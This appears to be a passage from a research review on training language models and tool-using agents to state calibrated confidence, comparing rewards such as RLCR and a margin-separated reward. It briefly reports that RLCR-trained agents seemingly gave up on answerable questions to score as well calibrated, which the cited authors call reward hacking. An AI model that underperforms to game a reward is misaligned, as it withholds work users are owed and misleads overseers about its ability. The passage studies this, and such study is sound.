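An agent is a model that works in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one that answered directly, one with instructions for using a tool, and one trained to use it with reinforcement learning. They measured each version's average confidence on the questions that all three got wrong.

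| Tool and questions | Direct answer | Tool, by instruction | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Running code made it less confident in them, but it was still badly overconfident, with 87% confidence in answers that were wrong. Xuan and colleagues think this is because code often fails with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that resembles an answer. That explanation is plausible, but the model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, so the experiment can't show whether the tool or the subject caused the difference.

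They then trained search agents with several rewards on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The next table shows the results on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that the agents had not trained on.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 35% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| | RLCR | 21% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| | Margin-separated | 37% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
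| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 41% | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| | RLCR | 24% | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| | Margin-separated | 41% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 42% | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| | RLCR | 33% | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| | Margin-separated | 42% | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The RLCR agents' confidence estimates scored very well, but the agents answered far fewer questions correctly. Their Brier scores were almost identical to their ECEs, which happens when nearly every confidence is close to 0% or 100%. The agents probably gave up on many questions they could have answered and stated almost no confidence in those answers, which made it easy to be well calibrated.

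The loss could also go unnoticed during training. RLCR raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on Natural Questions from 61% to 65%, but lowered it on HotpotQA from 55% to 49%. On the new questions, the agent's number of correct answers fell by two-fifths.

Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, although RLCR never pays more for a deliberate error than for an honest attempt. It does pay very little for an attempt that will probably fail, only 0.04 with a 20% chance of being right. The margin-separated reward adds a fixed bonus for right answers:

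right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − c)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × c²

Here c is the stated confidence, and β₁ and β₂ set the weight of the confidence terms. Under Tan and colleagues' conditions, stating honest confidence maximizes the expected reward only if the two weights are equal. If both are 1, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p + p², so an answer with a 20% chance of being right gets 0.24 instead of 0.04. In the experiment, training with this reward matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and cut ECE by about two-thirds.

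The agents trained with the margin-separated reward were better calibrated on new questions than on familiar ones. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, ECE was 0.15 on the new set, SimpleQA-verified, and 0.24 to 0.33 on the two training sets. The agent trained with the correctness-only reward also had a much higher AUROC on the new set, so right and wrong answers were probably easier to tell apart there. This weakens Xuan and colleagues' claim that the agents gained a general understanding of confidence.

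When the researchers replaced the old copy of Wikipedia with live web search, accuracy rose to between 71% and 85%. Agents trained with the margin-separated reward remained better calibrated than those trained only for correctness. But live search made the questions easier, and higher accuracy reduces an overconfident agent's calibration error even if its confidence doesn't change.

For maths agents that ran code, training with the margin-separated reward lowered ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but ECE was still above 0.5 on the much harder AIME competition problems.

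### The cost of a warm-up

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 500 worked examples before RLCR. This supervised warm-up improved calibration on new subjects but lowered accuracy there. The model got 50.9% of the new questions right after RLCR alone and 43.8% with the warm-up, below the untrained model's 47.8%. The warm-up barely changed accuracy on maths (72.7% without it, 72.2% with it), so testing on maths alone would have missed the loss. Damani and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had.

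CalibSFT did not lower Qwen3-8B's accuracy on general questions, even though it used 34,900 examples. Accuracy was 44.0% after RLCR alone and 45.7% with CalibSFT. One difference is that CalibSFT trains a model only on its own text, apart from the confidence values, while the warm-up included DeepSeek-R1's discussions of errors. Training on another model's text may change a model's behaviour more, but no experiment here tests that.

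### Why some of it carries over

One explanation is that models already contain information about their chances of being right, and training only teaches them to report it. The idea predates most of the methods in this section. As Damani and colleagues describe it, Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) prompted models to output "true" or "false" and used the probability as a measure of confidence. The title of Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper on fine-tuning for confidence, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, instead emphasizes the need for training. The two views are compatible if models have the information but need training to express it.

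The small amount of training required supports this explanation. ConfTuner reached its best results with 2,000 examples and four minutes of training, which is hardly enough for a model to learn from scratch what it does and doesn't know across several subjects. GPT-3 needed only 50 examples in its prompt.

A simple predictor trained on a model's internal activations for one subject generally doesn't work for others, though, which suggests that the information takes different forms in different subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such predictors carried over between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and maths. Damani and colleagues' linear probe had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on other datasets. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) likewise found that gains from probes and separate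 rating models did not consistently hold for code and factual questions.

These failures make it unlikely that a model has one confidence value that works everywhere and only needs to be read out. They don't rule out a common signal, because a probe learns whatever predicts correctness in its training data and may rely on clues found in only one subject even when a more general signal is available.

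Another explanation is that the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number, and that this habit is useful in any subject. Damani and colleagues tested it by adding or removing the written discussion of possible errors. On the six new sets, the discussion lowered the RLCR model's ECE from 0.26 to 0.21 and the correctness-only model's from 0.46 to 0.39. RLCR lowered it from 0.46 to 0.26 even without the discussion. Reasoning therefore helps, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement. (The RLCR model had practised the discussion throughout its training, so some of that benefit may remain when it skips the step.)

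Many researchers expect reinforcement learning to carry over better than supervised fine-tuning. Tan et al. and Wang et al. both cite a 2025 paper by Chu et al. whose title begins *SFT memorizes, RL generalizes*. The results for CalibSFT fit this view, since the supervised stage lowered AUROC on new tasks and reinforcement learning raised it again.

But ConfTuner is also a form of supervised fine-tuning, and it raised AUROC on new tasks for all three models. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone did not improve AUROC on new tasks in either Damani and colleagues' or Wang and colleagues' experiments. Whether training uses reinforcement learning may therefore matter less than how it treats the stated confidence. ConfTuner and RLCR both score the model's confidence in its own answer, while CalibSFT trains the model to copy a number. This difference would explain the pattern, but that is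 a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

Damani and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has a further advantage because the model's accuracy improves during training. The right confidence therefore keeps changing, so the model cannot succeed by memorizing a fixed number for each kind of question. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* offers some indirect support, attributing part of its companion's advantage on factual questions to learning from several stages of a model's training instead of only one.

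### Shifts that these tests leave out

None of the experiments in this section trains a model on easy questions and tests it on hard ones of exactly the same kind. Such a test would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of subject, and it would be easy to run on maths problems that already have difficulty ratings.

The experiments also don't compare languages. Confidence trained in one language may well carry over poorly to another, because hedging habits differ so much between languages. Percentages might carry over better than phrases, since their meaning doesn't depend on the language.

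The tasks are also short. Li and colleagues leave open how far ConfTuner's training extends to complex conversations, where a user might challenge an answer or add new facts. Xuan and colleagues tested agents of 3 to 7 billion parameters and say it is unclear how larger ones would behave. They used questions with a single right answer and did not test agents that write long reports or carry out plans over many steps. A correct result in that kind of work is often hard to define, and mistakes may not show until much later, so there may be no clear outcome against which to train or check an agent's confidence.
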